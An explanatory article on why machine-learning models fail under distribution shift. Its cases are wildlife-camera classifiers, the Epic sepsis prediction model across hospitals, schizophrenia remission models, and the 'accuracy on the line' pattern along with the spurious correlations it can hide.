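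Cropping the pictures partly tests this explanation, because it removes most of the background. It narrowed the gap from 22 points to 11, which is consistent with the network having relied on the background. However, cropping reduced errors at both familiar and new sites, and the error at new sites rose from 2.2 to 2.4 times the error at familiar ones. Cameras also differ in angle, lighting and type of flash, and the experiment did not vary these separately. The background is a likely cause, but the results don't show how much of the loss it accounts for.

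Conditions change even at a single site. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because the vegetation and animals changed with the seasons, which made the test harder when they divided the pictures at a single date.

A new region can also bring species that the classifier has never seen. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in such cases and propose dividing the task. A general detector finds the animal, and a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region identifies the species. This is a practical use of separability, because the features that make something look like an animal are much the same everywhere. The detector can therefore transfer, and biologists retrain only the classifier.

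Training methods designed for transfer have helped less. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results for networks trained on images from three of four cameras in the same collection and tested on the fourth. Ordinary training averaged 53.0 per cent accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 50.5 per cent. This is consistent with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which found that no such method clearly beats ordinary training. A second run of ordinary training averaged 48.6 per cent, a bigger change than switching between most of the methods made. Accuracy varied far more between cameras, from 43.2 per cent at the hardest site to 60.1 per cent at the easiest.

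Scores on such tests are now much higher because newer methods start from networks pretrained on very large sets of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that it is therefore unclear whether the methods themselves have improved.

### A sepsis warning used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

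The Epic Sepsis Model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that a patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The result was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, adds that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

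Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Changing the definition is a concept shift, even though the patients have not changed. Similarly, a cook's rule for predicting when a yolk stops running will seem unreliable to a customer for whom "firm" means crumbly.

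Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. The order may therefore predict sepsis well in old records but give little warning, and its meaning depends on how early a hospital's doctors tend to prescribe.

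*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version also applied the same fixed weights everywhere. Its published AUCs range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Studies score the model differently, so not all of this variation comes from differences between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues used one definition of sepsis and one scoring method in four health systems, and the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

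Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. All four health systems tuned it before using it. The table gives its results over 227,091 hospital visits.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
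| Flagged visits in which sepsis followed | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first in every system, but the same cut-off still performed differently from one system to another. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues think that the model is better at predicting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital. Infections that begin in hospital are more common in the two systems with the lowest AUCs. Those systems also treat more complicated patients, who stay longer, so the comparison can't isolate one cause of the lower AUCs.

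The study also does not show that local tuning produced the improvement. Epic had changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis used to train it as well, and none of the four systems tested the new version without tuning. Tuning is still a sensible response to concept shift. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

Cases like this don't show how often models fail. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, so in many cases there is no record of the model's accuracy. Researchers may also be more likely to examine a model that seems to be performing badly, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an expected success.

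### Treatment predictions in schizophrenia

About half the patients who relapse into schizophrenia respond too little to antipsychotic drugs, and doctors would like to know in advance which ones. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. The models had 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

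They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone scores 0.5.

| Patients in the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The ones the model learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Others in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Those in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
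| Those in the fifth trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Of the 18-point fall from 0.72 to 0.54, 12 points were lost when the models were tested on other patients in the same trial, which is a sign of overfitting rather than of a change in situation. The models lost another 6 points when tested on a different trial, a small drop in absolute terms but more than half of the 10 points by which they had exceeded chance. Regularity in learning was therefore the first condition to fail, because the models had learned only a weak pattern to transfer.

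Chekroud and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the remaining loss but could not determine which was right. First, the trials enrolled different kinds of patients, from teenagers to older adults, though the models did little better when moved between the most similar trials. Second, the data left out patients' social circumstances, which have predicted outcomes in other research. Third, the trials may have differed in how they recruited or treated people. Researchers cannot learn the effect of such a factor from one trial, because it is the same for every patient in that trial.

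Learning from four trials at once gives a model a chance to find relations that hold in all of them, but four is a small number if trials differ in many ways. The predictors also described the patients and not the trials, so they didn't record which trial each patient came from.

Other researchers blame the number of predictors. Østergaard's team responded to the 0.54 result by pointing to the "peaking phenomenon", in which predictions get worse once a model has too many inputs. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), models trained on 384 patients with 33 informative predictors generalised, while models that also had many uninformative predictors did not, even with 1,414 patients. Adding predictors often improved results on the training data, so a researcher looking only at those results would have had reason to add more.

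*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models that did transfer. They were trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Their balanced accuracy in predicting remission after three months was 62 to 69 per cent within each group and 64 to 66 per cent when tested on the other. A version with only eight or nine variables did about as well. These models predicted a later outcome than those of Chekroud and colleagues, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result counts against the idea that responses to antipsychotics depend too much on context for any model to transfer.

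### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* to look for a general pattern in transfer. They tested each model on unseen data from the situation where it had learned and on data from a different situation, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line. The models usually did worse in the new situation, but those that were better in the old one were also better in the new one, by a predictable amount.

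The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100 per cent. It converts each accuracy into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The pattern is then

probit(new accuracy) ≈ a × probit(old accuracy) + b

For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 84 per cent accuracy in the old situation should have about 76 per cent in the new one, and a model with 97.7 per cent should have about 92 per cent. The table shows how closely the points followed a line. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

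| Models learned from | New situation | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects | A new collection, gathered in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on other photographs | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

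This pattern is more informative than the error bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, which gives only an upper limit on the error in the new situation. Where the pattern holds, a developer can choose between models by their accuracy in the old situation.

Accuracy in familiar settings does not always predict accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at a new one. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the models evidently varied in how much they relied on the resulting differences in the images.

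A theorem in the same paper suggests when to expect a line. Suppose the features of each of two classes form a round, bell-shaped cloud in d-dimensional space, and each model separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the new situation, the clouds grow or shrink, move closer together or further apart, and shift in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that the models' accuracies then very probably lie near a line on the probit scale, with deviations of order 1/√d. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given model uses to separate the classes, so the shift hardly affects its answers.

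The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the models. Spurious features can violate this requirement. If most models have learned to use the colour of the ground, and that colour changes, the shift is along a direction that the models use. The shape of the data clouds also matters. When plain random noise was added to photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) reports that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy in the old situation do worse in the new one.

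### What the line can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line shows a weakness in the benchmarks. Some researchers had taken it as evidence that spurious features rarely do much harm in practice. The paper derives conditions that a new situation must meet to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so they may never have tested for this reliance.

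Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model could do well in every hospital where most X-rays of collapsed lungs show treated patients, but it would fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

An example with eggs shows how an average can hide the problem. A cook has two rules for predicting how firm a boiled egg will be. One uses a rough guess at the boiling time, and the other also uses the size of the pot. In the cook's own kitchen, where eggs that boil for a long time are always in the big pot, the first rule is right for about 80 per cent of eggs and the second for about 92 per cent. The cook then tests both rules on eggs from many other kitchens.

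| Kitchens in the test | Share of eggs | Time only | Time and pot size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same habit with pots as at home | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| Pots chosen at random | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| All kitchens | 100% | 80% | 84% |

The rule that is better at home is also better on average elsewhere, but it is much worse for a quarter of the eggs. A test that covered only kitchens with the same habit would not have revealed this problem.

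Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real collections:

1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each collection and recorded which examples from the new situation each model got right.
2. A program searched for a large subset of those examples on which the models with higher accuracy in the old situation did worse.
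3. They checked the result on models that had played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on the old and new data was +0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total. For pictures from a new wildlife camera, it was +0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of about 1,000. The wildlife subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded pictures tended to show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The correlation was close to zero on the hardest examples, so the subsets were not just made up of those.

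Three-quarters of the images can go against the overall trend because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. For example, if a better model gains 10 points on a quarter of the images and loses 1 point on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 1.75 points. The negative correlation for X-rays therefore doesn't show that better models did much worse on most patients.

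The subsets are also hard to recognise. A condition labelled "Pleural Other" was present in 68 per cent of the X-ray subset and 61 per cent of all the new X-rays, a difference far too small for a doctor to identify which patients are at risk. The final check used new models but the same images, so it doesn't show that anyone could find the corresponding group among future patients.

A test that shows the line can be a good guide to average accuracy in hospitals like those in the test, but a poor guide to what will happen with an unusual group of patients or in a hospital where a practice such as the timing of X-rays is different.

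### Recognising an unfamiliar situation in use

A model can do less harm if it or its users can detect when its predictions are unreliable. Scores from the second version of Epic's model proved erratic in a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. But between 10 and 30 per cent of the sepsis cases in the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood count, and therefore had no usable warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these cases, so their results cover only patients with usable scores.

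A more general approach is to measure how far a new input is from the training data and flag it if the distance is large. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried this with the features of CLIP, the network trained on captioned images. The most distant examples were generally not the ones on which better models did worse. On some collections, the correlation between old and new accuracy was more strongly positive for the distant examples than for a random selection. Distance measures how unusual an input looks, so it can miss the failure of a shortcut, which happens when a familiar-looking feature goes with a different answer.

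Spurious features can also make it harder to detect unfamiliar inputs. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested methods for detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. The methods performed much worse as the correlation between background and class in the training data increased. The hardest inputs to detect had a familiar background but contained nothing from any known class. A camera-trap classifier that has learned to associate a certain clearing with deer may therefore assign a high probability to "deer" when a species missing from its training data appears there.

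Another method is to measure how often several models agree, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. When the models' accuracy in the new situation is linearly related to their accuracy in the old one, their rates of agreement in the two situations tend to be linearly related too, so a developer can use agreement to estimate accuracy in the new situation. But models that learned the same shortcut can agree and all be wrong.

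Checking predictions against outcomes avoids these problems if the outcomes are reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients. Chekroud and colleagues suggest testing a model on later patients from the place where it was trained and using it only there, so that it has to transfer over time but not between places.

Once a model is in use, it can affect the outcomes that people use to check it. The four health systems count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to order them, and so make a false alarm look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived. This is some reassurance, although the old version had been producing alerts for years and could already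 have affected that rate. They would have preferred to run both versions without alerting clinicians and compare the scores with what happened, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.
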